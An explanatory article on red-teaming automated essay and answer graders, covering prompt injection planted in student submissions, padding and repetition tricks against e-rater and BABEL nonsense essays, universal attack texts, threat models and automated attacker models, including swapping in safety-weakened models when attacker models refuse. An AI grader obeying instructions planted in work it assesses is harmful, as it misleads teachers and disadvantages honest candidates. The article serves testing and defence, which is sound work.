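# Red-teaming automated graders and examiners built on language models

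## What an automated grader is and why it can be manipulated

An automated grader is a computer system that gives a score or verdict to a piece of work, such as a school answer, an essay, a computer program or a scientific manuscript. Testing companies have used such software for decades. Older graders had to learn from a large number of answers that people had already scored. Newer ones run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and take far less effort to set up. Li, Filippov and colleagues note in *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) that a teacher can start using one by writing the grading criteria in ordinary language.

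Those written criteria and their score levels make up the *rubric*. The *submission* is the work being graded, whatever form it takes. Some systems, called *examiners*, also question the candidate in speech or typed conversation and score the answers.

Automated graders are most visible in schools. CoGrader, which sells an essay grader, says it has more than 100,000 teachers as users in the press release *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (EdTech Chronicle, 2026). The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) describes tools that Legend.org is developing for a consortium of 400 schools. The tools are meant to make a first pass over papers, exams and recorded presentations before the teacher chooses the final grade. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a pipeline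 for a university course on economics and computing, in which two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini grade each answer and write feedback, and a third copy picks the better result.

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro et al., 2026) lists hiring and research as fields besides education where language models now act as judges. AI developers also use them to rank the outputs of other models or to filter data. The technical literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

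### The grading prompt

A language model takes in a text, the *prompt*, and produces a continuation. To turn one into a grader, someone writes a template with blanks. For each submission, a program fills in the blanks, sends the finished prompt to the model and extracts the score from the reply. The template that Li and colleagues used opens with an instruction to grade as an expert instructor, followed by the question, the student's answer, a reference answer (a model solution for comparison) and the rubric. In many systems, the reference answer and the numerical score are optional. For example, the template in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) has no detailed rubric and can have the model return one of five verdicts, such as "contradictory" or "irrelevant", instead of a number.

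Here is an invented prompt of the common type, with a wrong answer already in place.

> You are an experienced science teacher. Grade the student's answer with the rubric below.
>
> Question: Why is it warmer in Chicago in July than in January?
>
> Student answer: The Earth goes round the Sun in an oval. In July it is closer to the Sun, so it gets hotter.
>
> Reference answer: The Earth spins on a tilted axis. In July its northern half leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes Chicago more directly and the days last longer.
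>
> Rubric: 4 = tilt, with both effects (more direct sunlight, longer days). 3 = tilt, with one effect. 2 = tilt alone. 1 = a true fact about the Earth's orbit, but no correct cause. 0 = nothing true or relevant.
>
> Reply with a score from 0 to 4 and one sentence of explanation.

The orbit is slightly oval, but the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July, so the student has the cause wrong. A competent grader returns a 1. This is the *clean score*, the score that the same grader gives the same submission without an attack.

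*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) expresses the arrangement as *R* = *P*(*X*, *C*), where *X* is the work to be judged, *C* is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and *P* is the model that uses both to produce the result *R*. If *X* is a single piece of work, the result is typically a score, as it is for the seasons answer. If *X* contains two pieces, the result is a preference, and if it contains more, the result is a ranking.

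### Why the design is exposed

The formula has *X* and *C* as separate arguments, but the model receives them as one string. Software first splits the whole prompt into tokens (words and fragments of words), so the teacher's rubric and the student's answer form a single sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that in language-model applications generally, all of this text passes through the same layers of the network, whatever its origin. The label "Student answer:" is more text in that sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. If a student types a sentence addressed to the grader into the answer box, the model therefore receives it in the same sequence as the teacher's instructions.

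Security engineers have seen a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. They prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix can't be applied to language models. A model has no separate categories of instruction and data and only predicts the next token, so the weakness may never go away entirely. The survey of vulnerabilities is somewhat more hopeful. It lists possible remedies, such as blocks of data that the model cannot treat as instructions, and training that makes a model respect labels like "untrusted document". But it presents these as research directions, so it agrees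 with David C that language models have no equivalent fix today.

Not every attack on a vulnerable grader succeeds. Wanjura and colleagues found that most of the leading models they tested largely resisted simple planted instructions, while Li and colleagues concluded that current graders remain highly vulnerable. These findings can both be right because the two teams tested different models with different attacks.

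Every submission to a grader comes from somebody who would like a high score. An assistant that summarises web pages has the same weakness, but most of the pages it meets will be harmless. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special powers that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. The grader's special power is to award marks. David C also passes on a rule of thumb for safe design, that a model which reads a person's text should have no more privileges than that person. A grader seems unable to follow this rule, because its whole purpose is to set marks and students may not set their own. A designer can still limit the damage by leaving the final grade to a teacher, as Legend.org says it will, provided the teacher looks at the work and does not just confirm the grader's mark.

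Some designs create more opportunity for manipulation. One template in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* puts several questions and answers into a single prompt to save effort. The prompt tells the model to grade each answer independently, but the text of each answer is still in the model's context while it grades the others.

### Two ways to fail

An attack can make a grader go wrong in two different ways. One is that the grader *obeys the submission*. Suppose the student leaves the mistaken explanation of the seasons unchanged and adds a remark that the marking rules have changed in the student's favour. If the model takes the remark as part of its assignment, it returns a 4, even though the same model, asked separately, would call the explanation wrong. Li and colleagues saw traces of this in the grader's explanations for successfully attacked scores, which often referred to the updated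 instruction it was following. Invented examples of generous marking, planted in the submission, belong in the same category because, although they contain no command, they work only if the model treats the student's text as guidance on how to mark.

The other failure is that the submission *misleads the grader about its quality*. The student gives no instructions, but makes the same mistake at greater length, in a confident tone and with astronomical vocabulary. The model applies the rubric as the teacher intended and gives the answer a 3 because it resembles answers that deserve one. Machine learning researchers use the broader term *adversarial example*, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. Al Masoud and colleagues survey work of both kinds: planted instructions that make a judge choose the attacker's preferred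 response, and studies of how robust language models are as assessors.

The two failures are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop graders from following commands in submissions. Answers could still win undeserved scores by seeming better than they are, because a grader has to read an answer to judge it. A filter that searches for commands has the same limitation. Some cases are hard to classify. A student might claim in the answer that an expert has already checked it. That claim is neither a command nor part of the answer's substance, and if it raised the score, it would not be obvious which failure had occurred.

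### The terms of attack testing

Developers and researchers look for these failures by attacking the grader themselves. NIST defines *red teaming* as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. A *red-team campaign* against a grader is an organised attempt to find and measure its weaknesses by making it fail in a way the testers have defined beforehand, such as by giving the seasons answer a 3 or a 4. This differs from an accuracy test, which measures agreement on ordinary work. CoGrader reports that its grader came within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 student responses. Even if that figure is sound, it does not measure how the grader handles an answer written to deceive it.

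Each campaign needs a *threat model*, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can change. In Li and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a student who wants a higher score and adds text to an answer without altering the answer itself. The student usually submits only once, sees only the final score, and does not know which model does the grading or what the prompt and rubric contain. Li and colleagues criticised an earlier study for assuming that attackers know the question or the system's detailed behaviour, which examination candidates seldom do. Their criticism is fair for examinations but weaker for a homework platform that lets students resubmit until they are satisfied. A campaign for such a platform would need to assume a stronger attacker.

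An attacker who does not know the questions in advance needs a text that works on all of them. A *universal attack* is one fixed text meant to raise scores on many different questions. Li and colleagues express the aim as a sum. Write *f*(*q*, *a*, *r*) for the score that the grader gives answer *a* to question *q* under rubric *r*. The attacker then looks for the added text *x* that makes the total of

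*f*(*q*, *a* + *x*, *r*) − *f*(*q*, *a*, *r*)

as large as possible over all the questions and answers. The second term is the clean score. A universal attack is also the easiest kind to share, since one student can pass it to another who is sitting a different paper.

*Prompt injection* means placing text in the material a model processes so that the model treats it as an instruction. This is how a grader comes to follow instructions in a submission. In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the system's user and types to the model. In an *indirect* injection, as *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes it, the attacker cannot reach the model and hides the instruction in a document, e-mail or web page that the model will read later. The standard example is a grading task. Both David C and *Defending Against Prompt Injection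 with DataFilter* (2025) use a job candidate whose CV contains a line meant for the software that assesses it.

When a teacher or a school runs the grader, an injection in student work is indirect, because the teacher or school is the user and the student is an outside party. NIST observes that in many indirect attacks the person harmed is the user, and here the teacher gets a false idea of what the student knows. An injection against an examiner is direct, because the candidate converses with the model, can watch how it reacts and can try again in the next turn.

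A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a chatbot produce output that its safety training forbids, such as instructions for a crime. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, whereas NIST defines it by its purpose of getting around restrictions on what the model may produce. NIST's definition suits graders better, because a grader that awards a 4 is giving a routine score and breaks no such restriction.

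A *guard model* is a separate model that screens submissions or the grader's replies for signs of manipulation. Li and colleagues used one to reject suspicious answers before marking and another to catch odd reasoning in the grader's explanations. NIST cautions that attackers can also target these detectors, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, and a guard that recognises planted text has established only that an injection is present. A school may still want to know about a failed attempt to cheat. It cannot rely on the grader itself to report one, because Wanjura and colleagues found that models which resisted an injection almost never mentioned it.

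### How a grader test differs from a chatbot safety test

Most published experience with red-teaming language models comes from chatbots, where testers try to obtain harmful text. NIST classifies that goal as *misuse enablement*, which means circumventing the owner's limits on a system's use. Manipulating a grader is an *integrity violation*, in which the system performs its task wrongly to the attacker's advantage.

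A successful attack on a grader is harder for a tester to recognise than a successful jailbreak. A jailbreak's success is usually obvious from the output, and a second model can check thousands of replies for forbidden content. A manipulated grader returns a 4 and a polite sentence about the seasons, which give a harmful-content filter nothing to detect. A person who sees only the number can't tell whether the answer earned the 4, the added text produced it, or the grader made an ordinary marking error. To identify the manipulation, the tester has to know that the same answer gets a 1 without the added text.

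## Tests of scoring software that takes no instructions

Older scoring programs have no way to follow an instruction, in a submission or anywhere else. E-rater, the essay scorer that Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed for tests such as the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, works by measurement. It looks for grammar errors, for example, and measures how varied the sentences are and how long and rare the words. A linear regression turns these measurements into a score:

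score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is one measurement and each *b* is a weight. ETS sets the weights by fitting the formula to human-scored essays.

E-rater cannot obey a plea for full marks written into an essay. The formula would treat the plea as a few more words of a certain length and rarity. A bad essay can get a high score only if its measurements resemble those of a good one. Tests of such software therefore isolate one kind of failure, in which a submission misleads the grader about its quality.

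Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, traces the weakness to the 1960s, when Ellis Page developed the first automated essay scoring system. Page had no direct measure of good word choice, so he proposed counting the words that were not on a list of common ones, on the assumption that better writers use rarer words. Perelman calls such a measurement a *proxy*. He compares it to judging how well-read people are by the number of books in their home, when interior decorators also buy books by the foot. An attack on this kind of scorer adds the features it measures, such as rare words, without improving the writing.

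### The e-rater challenge

Several years before ETS began using e-rater on the GRE, its researchers invited people to fool the software. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), they collected essays from 27 writers, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing-assessment specialists, according to a later ETS summary. The researchers told the writers how e-rater worked, including its specific techniques and the cue words it detected. Each writer had to write two essays on each of two GRE topics, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and explain why.

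Two trained readers also scored every essay from 1 to 6 using the normal GRE criteria. They knew the general aim of the study but not what any writer was trying to do. The researchers then compared e-rater's score with the average of the readers' scores.

The writers expected e-rater to score 30 of the 63 essays too high, and it did so for 26. It was at least one point too high on 20 of these and at least three points too high on three. The writers had less success getting e-rater to score essays too low, managing it in 10 of 24 attempts. Across all 63 essays, e-rater came within one point of a reader about 65% of the time, while the two readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time.

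The simplest trick, repetition, produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers'. Some writers repeated the same paragraphs, and others repeated one paragraph with a reworded opening, a few substituted words and the sentences in a new order. E-rater also overrated essays that rambled, argued badly or missed the point when they contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by an American association of English teachers, adds that some essays which received a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from the readers reused key phrases from the question and simply agreed with it, although the task was to analyse it. E-rater underrated some essays with subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions.

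The success rate of 26 out of 30 may overstate how well the tricks worked. The writers composed new essays for the study, so e-rater's scores could be compared only with the readers' judgments, not with its scores for the same essays without the tricks. A separate study in the ETS collection found that e-rater's scores tended to cluster in the middle of the scale. This clustering makes scores for weak essays too high even when nobody is trying to trick the software, so some of the half-point successes may be ordinary error. It can't explain a 6 for an essay made of repeated paragraphs, however. One such essay is enough for an invited challenge to show that a weakness exists, but the challenge reveals little about how often repetition works, because the writers chose and mixed their own tricks.

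ETS acted on the results. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) note in *Stumping e-rater*, a short chapter on the same study, that later versions of the software flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to human raters. When ETS introduced e-rater into GRE scoring in 2008, it used the software to check a human score. If the two scores differed by more than half a point, a second person read the essay, and the final mark was the average of the two human scores. Perelman quotes a later ETS web page with a different rule, which averages the human and e-rater scores if they closely agree. A blatant trick gains nothing under either rule if the human reader notices it, but with averaging, a slightly inflated e-rater score can raise the final mark.

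### Essays without meaning

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces meaningless paragraphs of long, rare words in plausible sentence patterns. In one of its essays, gravity catalyses brains, and a single gamma ray may receive two different pendulums. The team built it in four weeks, meeting once a week, and all four scoring engines they could access gave its essays high scores. Pearson, another testing company, had refused Perelman access to its scorer in 2012 because he wanted to show why it didn't work.

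To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use ETS's online GRE practice tests. BABEL's essays were normally about 500 words long, so he made longer ones by shuffling together the paragraphs of two outputs on the same keywords. He reports scores for 38 essays. None scored below 4, and 16 received the top score of 6. All but two of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, which he takes as evidence that e-rater rewards length. His argument would be stronger if he also reported the lengths of the other 22 essays. On his web page *BABEL Generator*, Perelman mentions a further essay, not counted among the 38, that received a 0 as off-topic, with a warning that it was too long.

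ETS repeated the test on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 real questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with extra measurements, including one for coherence, lowered many scores on three of the tasks but changed little or nothing on the other two. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

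As a remedy, they trained a classifier to detect BABEL essays, using e-rater's own measurements of those essays and of real student essays with similar e-rater scores. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays that it had not seen in training. The task was easy because BABEL's vocabulary is so extreme that its sophistication scores did not overlap with those of the real essays. E-rater's regression gives credit for rare words even when no student writes that way, and the classifier detects this unrealistic vocabulary. Out of 434,656 essays from real examinations, the classifier flagged 90 by the paper's detailed count (its abstract gives 76). Human raters had given all but one of those 90 essays the lowest score or no score.

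Perelman replied that nobody needs the detector, since no student can run BABEL in an examination room. Students can memorise long words and inflate their paragraphs, and he expects the detector to miss essays written that way. Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They call BABEL an extreme case and think essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch, but they doubt that a small amount of nonsense would fool e-rater as successfully as BABEL does.

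They had also begun work on a more general test. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar lists, and averages the similarity over all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays had lower averages than student essays on all five tasks. But the ranges overlapped considerably on the task that asked students to compare two sources, so any cut-off for that task would either miss some BABEL essays or flag some student essays.

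The two sides also disagree about why BABEL scored so well. Cahill and colleagues attribute the scores partly to the absence of grammatical errors. But Perelman's excerpts contain errors, including wrong articles, and he cites research in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, caught only about 40% of article errors. His explanation, that e-rater missed faults it was supposed to measure, fits the excerpts better.

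Chatbots have since made Perelman's point about the examination room less important for homework, where a student can submit a machine-written essay that reads well. In *AI-generated Essays*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), most of them at ETS, report limitations in e-rater on such essays and call for new ways to measure deeper thinking.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers need a *perturbation experiment* to find out whether a few long words help a student, because BABEL and the e-rater challenge cannot show this. They alter existing answers by a fixed rule and compare the new scores with the original scores. Over many answers, the comparison shows how often the trick raises a score and by how much.

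In a 2014 test summarised by Cahill and colleagues, Bejar and colleagues at ETS automatically replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. He is right that the test doesn't show the effect of heavier substitution, but it does put a limit on what a student could gain by memorising a short list of such synonyms.

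Higgins and Heilman, also in 2014, applied the method to three open-source scorers of short answers. They made answers longer, added words from the question or added general academic vocabulary. According to Cahill and colleagues, some of these simple changes significantly affected scores, and the three programs differed greatly in how vulnerable they were. These differences would have been hard to predict from the programs' design alone, which is a good reason to attack each scorer separately.

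A short-answer scorer has a narrower job than e-rater, because it checks whether an answer has the right content and mostly ignores style. *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) tested such scorers on standard datasets, using fake answers that ranged from random characters and shuffled words to text from a language model. The scorers accepted up to 60% of the answers made by shuffling the words of real ones.

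A shuffled answer to the question about the seasons would contain "tilted", "axis" and "sunlight" in an order that explains nothing, so a scorer that accepts it is responding to vocabulary. But the 60% overstates how well an ignorant student could do, because the student would first have to know which words belong in the answer. Random characters require no knowledge, so even a low acceptance rate for them would be more worrying.

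In 2020, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing looked for phrases a student could memorise to fool a grader based on BERT, an earlier language model that developers often retrain to sort texts into categories such as "correct" and "incorrect". They found two-word trigger phrases that, in some cases, changed the verdict when added to a student's answer without meaningfully changing its content. If such a phrase worked on many questions, it would be a universal attack.

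A teacher who glances at the paper might still notice an odd phrase, so in later work from 2024 Filighera and colleagues used changes that look like normal writing. They inserted adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers without making them correct. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the altered answers deceived graders built on BERT and on T5, another language model of that generation, and that human graders seldom detected the manipulation. This matters for any school that relies on a teacher to review the machine's marks, because a teacher who read the answers would notice repeated paragraphs or shuffled words, but probably not an extra adverb in a wrong answer.

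*Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) tested an essay scorer built on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Models of this family represent each word in the context of the words around it, and they agree with human raters more closely than scorers that use hand-made measurements. The DeBERTa scorer was still highly susceptible to simple duplication of the essay's text, essentially the same trick that produced the largest gaps for e-rater in 2001. ETS dealt with the trick by adding a flag to its own product, which does not protect a new model that someone else trains on marked essays.

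### Retests on language-model graders

In these experiments, the researchers trained BERT, T5 and DeBERTa on marked answers to produce a grade, without a written rubric or instructions. These models are related to the ones behind chatbots, and the title of Ravindran and Choi's paper calls their scorer "LLM-based". The results show that some of e-rater's weaknesses persisted in neural scorers, but a grader that works from a prompt could behave differently.

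The old tricks of adding length and reusing the question's words have counterparts aimed at prompted graders, namely padding and restating the rubric. There is less evidence on the other tricks. Li, Zhou and colleagues discuss the experiments with shuffled words and inserted adjectives, but they use different methods in their own attacks on seven prompted models. One attack adds a string of text optimized by a search procedure to produce the desired verdict, and another instructs the model to play a role. Success with either does not show whether a duplicated answer or a few extra adverbs would fool the same grader.

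BABEL text has been tried informally on a chatbot at least once. In *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, the blogger curmudgucation posed as a student who wanted help and gave ChatGPT some leftover BABEL text. This tested ChatGPT's writing advice, not the score a grader with a rubric would give. A proper retest of duplication would take comparatively little work. A tester could submit the wrong answer about the seasons once, then submit two copies of it in the same box, repeat this with a few hundred other answers, and count how many scores rise.

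## How a campaign is planned and what carries over from chatbot safety testing

A red-team campaign tests a grader for known tricks, such as submitting duplicated answers, and also looks for tricks that nobody has listed yet. Its planners first have to decide which failures matter and who could cause them. The main published guidance on red-teaming covers generative AI in general, and most of its examples are chatbots and assistants.

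Red-teaming guides divide the work differently. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four steps: choose the testers, decide which version of the system they will attack, supply instructions and an interface, and turn the findings into repeatable tests. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour in use. OWASP lists eight steps for beginners, from defining the scope to retesting after repairs, and has since added a manual with eight phases. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes four typical steps in *Red teaming for Gen AI harms* but finds no single formula. Combined, the guides give roughly this order: scope, threat model, testers, manual probing, automation, scoring, reporting, retest.

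Following the steps does not guarantee a useful result. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors reviewed industry cases and the research literature. They accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They propose a bank of questions for planners to answer. A school buying a grader could take the same approach, because a vendor's claim to have red-teamed it means little unless the vendor explains which attackers the testers imitated, how many tries they had and what counted as a failure.

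### Scope

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. It recommends starting from the real-world harm a failure could cause and working backwards to the attacks that could lead to it.

The harm from a grader is an undeserved score or, where candidates compete for places, an unfair rank. In a pass-or-fail course, raising the score for a wrong answer about the seasons from 1 to 2 may matter only if it lets the student pass. In a competition, that extra point can push an honest candidate below the cutoff, and that candidate will probably never learn why.

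Ahmad and colleagues suggest that, for each area they test, planners ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the seasons quiz, the risk is a false mark. It affects the teacher and the other students, and it comes from a student who doesn't know the answer.

A campaign should test the whole system. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks developed against a bare model may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the surrounding software will miss its weaknesses. In a grader, a tester who pastes answers straight into the model bypasses any software that extracts text from an uploaded file, fills in the prompt template, reads the score from the model's reply or sends odd cases to a teacher.

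Planners can also rule out attacks that the target model isn't capable enough to follow. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, which a small model may be unable to read. Larger models often can read it, and in Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 family they were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. A school should therefore not assume that a grader becomes safer when its vendor switches to a more capable model.

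### The threat model

Microsoft's team describes each case by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In one example, a scammer sends an e-mail with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises messages, and the assistant passes on a malicious link. The same five parts can describe an attack on a grader. A student (the actor) plants a remark (the technique) in an answer on the quiz platform (the system). The grader has no barrier between instructions and data (the weakness), so it gives a 4 to an answer worth 1 (the impact).

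Someone attacking a public chatbot can usually rephrase a refused request as many times as they like, but candidates work under tighter and more varied restrictions. The table gives typical assumptions for three cases. A real campaign would replace these assumptions with the facts of its own system.

| | Proctored exam | Repeatable homework with visible scores | Paper under review |
|---|---|---|---|
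| **Attacker's knowledge** | The subject and the general format, but not the questions, the rubric or the grading model | The questions and the score of every earlier try, from which the student can infer parts of the rubric | The whole paper and any published review criteria, with perhaps a guess at the model |
| **Number of tries** | One, possibly after rehearsal on another grader | As many as the platform allows | One per submission, after unlimited rehearsal on public models |
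| **Channel** | Typed answers under supervision, so the candidate must memorise any attack | An answer box or uploaded file, with free use of copy and paste | The manuscript file, including text that a human reader may not see |
| **Gain** | A higher mark, or a pass instead of a fail | Course credit, and a working trick to pass on | Acceptance, or a higher rank than competing papers |

The exam column largely follows the assumptions of Li and colleagues, but an attacker who can submit only once may have practised the attack many times beforehand. In one of their experiments, an automated attacker refined its text on separate practice questions, using a grader's scores, before the researchers tried the finished text on the real ones. A student with access to any similar grader could rehearse in the same way, so a realistic exam test should let testers practise elsewhere and then hold them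 to one attempt.

An examiner can need two threat models if it is used for both practice and exams. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) describe a typed examiner that they introduced as voluntary practice in a university course and later used in a proctored exam. Students who have practised with an examiner all semester know how it asks follow-up questions and which answers it accepts. A threat model for the exam that assumes they are new to the system would underestimate them.

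For homework, the number of tries can matter more than the quality of the attack. Suppose that an attack succeeds on one try in ten, that the tries are independent and that the platform keeps the best score. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

which comes to about 65% for ten tries. A test that allowed one submission per answer would put the same attack at 10%. Honest students who resubmit also benefit from random variation in the marks, so a fair comparison must give the unattacked answers ten tries as well.

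The gain matters because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, practical security aims to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. A homework question is worth little, but attacking it takes almost no effort when the platform scores every try immediately. A platform could increase the effort required by limiting resubmissions or delaying scores, without changing the model.

### Testers and subject experts

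Ahmad and colleagues recommend outside testers because they bring specialist knowledge and because their independence reduces real or apparent conflicts of interest. A vendor that tests its own grader has an interest in a good result. NIST also links the quality of red-teaming to the testers' background and expertise, in a passage quoted in *OWASP Red Teaming*, a blog post by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools.

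Subject experts judge whether an output is dangerous in chatbot tests, but in grader tests they have to judge what score a submission deserves. If an attacker adds a planted remark to an unchanged answer, testers can show that the mark moved by comparing it with the clean answer's score. If the attacker rewrites the answer to sound more authoritative, the rewrite may also have improved it, and only someone who knows the subject can tell how much of the increase was deserved. Any competent science teacher can do this for the seasons question, but a mathematical proof or a research paper requires specialists.

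A second language model is a poor substitute for human experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges work well on simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. A model that checks whether a score was deserved is also an automated grader, so the text that misled the first grader may mislead it too.

Practice seems to lag behind this advice. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke bad outputs. All had a computer science background, and none reported working with experts from outside computing on red-teaming. Only eight included some form of human checking in their evaluations. The sample represents academic research better than company red teams, since 15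 of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry.

Ten interviewees reused existing datasets, and they often adopted the datasets' definitions of harm too. A dataset of prompts about crime or hate speech has no category for an undeserved mark, so a team that reused one to red-team a grader would test for the wrong thing.

The other habit is testing one exchange at a time, as 19 of the 22 did. This suits a written answer that a student submits once, but not an examiner, because a candidate can spend several turns establishing a false claim before relying on it. One interviewee who studied longer conversations said a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request made outright but answer it after several turns that conceal the purpose.

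### Probing by hand

Ahmad and colleagues advise matching the testers' access to the campaign's goals. Early versions without safeguards show a model's underlying weaknesses, while the finished product shows what users will encounter. For a grader, one group could test the bare grading prompt and another the complete system, including any guard model. Testers who play exam candidates should not see the rubric. Another tester with full access can look for weaknesses faster, but the report should not present those results as something a candidate achieved.

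A campaign should start with simple attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have slipped past a detector for phishing, the theft of passwords through fake sites. The attackers used simple changes such as cropping or stretching a logo. More elaborate attacks use gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the model's output. Calculating gradients usually requires full access to the model, which a student almost never has. A few teachers and students working for an afternoon with a sample rubric may imitate the real threat better than a gradient-based search.

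Testers need good records if their findings are to serve as evidence. Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to document each prompt with its output, the type of problem, its severity and the reasons for that rating. A grader campaign should also record the original answer, the exact change made to it, the scores before and after, the expert's mark and the model version.

### When the attacking model refuses

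People can't write thousands of attacks by hand, and a model may respond differently to the same text when run again. Microsoft's team therefore built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates variations of a prompt, runs attack strategies and scores the replies. In many automated tests, one language model writes the attacks, the system under test responds and another model judges the response.

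The model that writes the attacks may refuse to write them, because its developers trained it to turn down requests that look malicious. Challen and Zilles had a related problem when they had language models play cheating students. Their production model's safety filters rejected some of the role descriptions, so they used an older model, GPT-4o, instead. Li and colleagues chose a modified version of Google's Gemma for its weakened safety standards, and PyRIT can use uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4.

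Such substitutes solve the problem, but an older or modified model may write worse attacks than a determined student would, which would make the grader look safer than it is. Refusals can also distort the results. If the attacking model replies that it cannot help with cheating and the software pastes that reply into the submission, the test records a failed attack although no attack took place. Testers should count refusals separately and have people write some of the attacks.

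The company that hosts a model can also object. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a man whose lab generated harmful content as part of its research. He said OpenAI had flagged the lab for violating its terms and banned it from its API, the interface through which programs use its models. Trying to inflate a quiz score is much milder, but a team would still be wise to ask its provider before sending thousands of such attempts.

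### A new goal and a new success check

Automated attack programs built for chatbot testing usually try to elicit harmful content, and they use a safety classifier to detect success. That classifier would not flag a grader's reply, so an unmodified program would record every inflated score as a failed attack.

Li and colleagues adapted PAIR, a method in which one model writes a jailbreak, reads the chatbot's reply and revises its attempt. In their version, the model tries to raise the grader's scores, and its feedback is the average change in score over a batch of practice answers. After each round, the program keeps the new text if it beats the previous best. The researchers point out that a score is a more direct signal than a chatbot's prose.

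However, a higher score alone doesn't show that an attack worked. An attacker that is free to edit the seasons answer might explain the Earth's tilt, and the grader would be right to raise the mark. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because their attacker only adds the same text to every answer, and that text is unlikely to contain the correct answer to any particular question. A campaign that allows rewriting needs the subject experts again, to judge whether the new answer deserves its mark.

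### A model trained to attack any goal

Adapting an attack program by hand for every new goal takes work. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tried to train one model at NVIDIA that would accept any goal described in ordinary language.

A large model first expands the description of a goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and written criteria for success. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, receives one of these examples with a suggested disguise and writes an attack. The target model responds, and a judge model applies the criteria. Training then rewards Qwen3-8B according to the result. In the best-performing scheme, the reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed attack and −0.2 for output that contained no readable attack. Qwen3-8B had undergone ordinary safety training, so the experiment also shows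 that a team can train an attacker without starting from an uncensored model.

The 15 training goals mostly concerned offensive content, such as insults and threats. On these goals, the best version succeeded in 85% of attacks, compared with 33.89% for the same model before training. Padmakumar and colleagues then tested it on six goals absent from its training, including malware and code that calls for non-existent software packages. Its average success rate on these was 29.35%, compared with 20.87% before training, while another version reached 37.8%.

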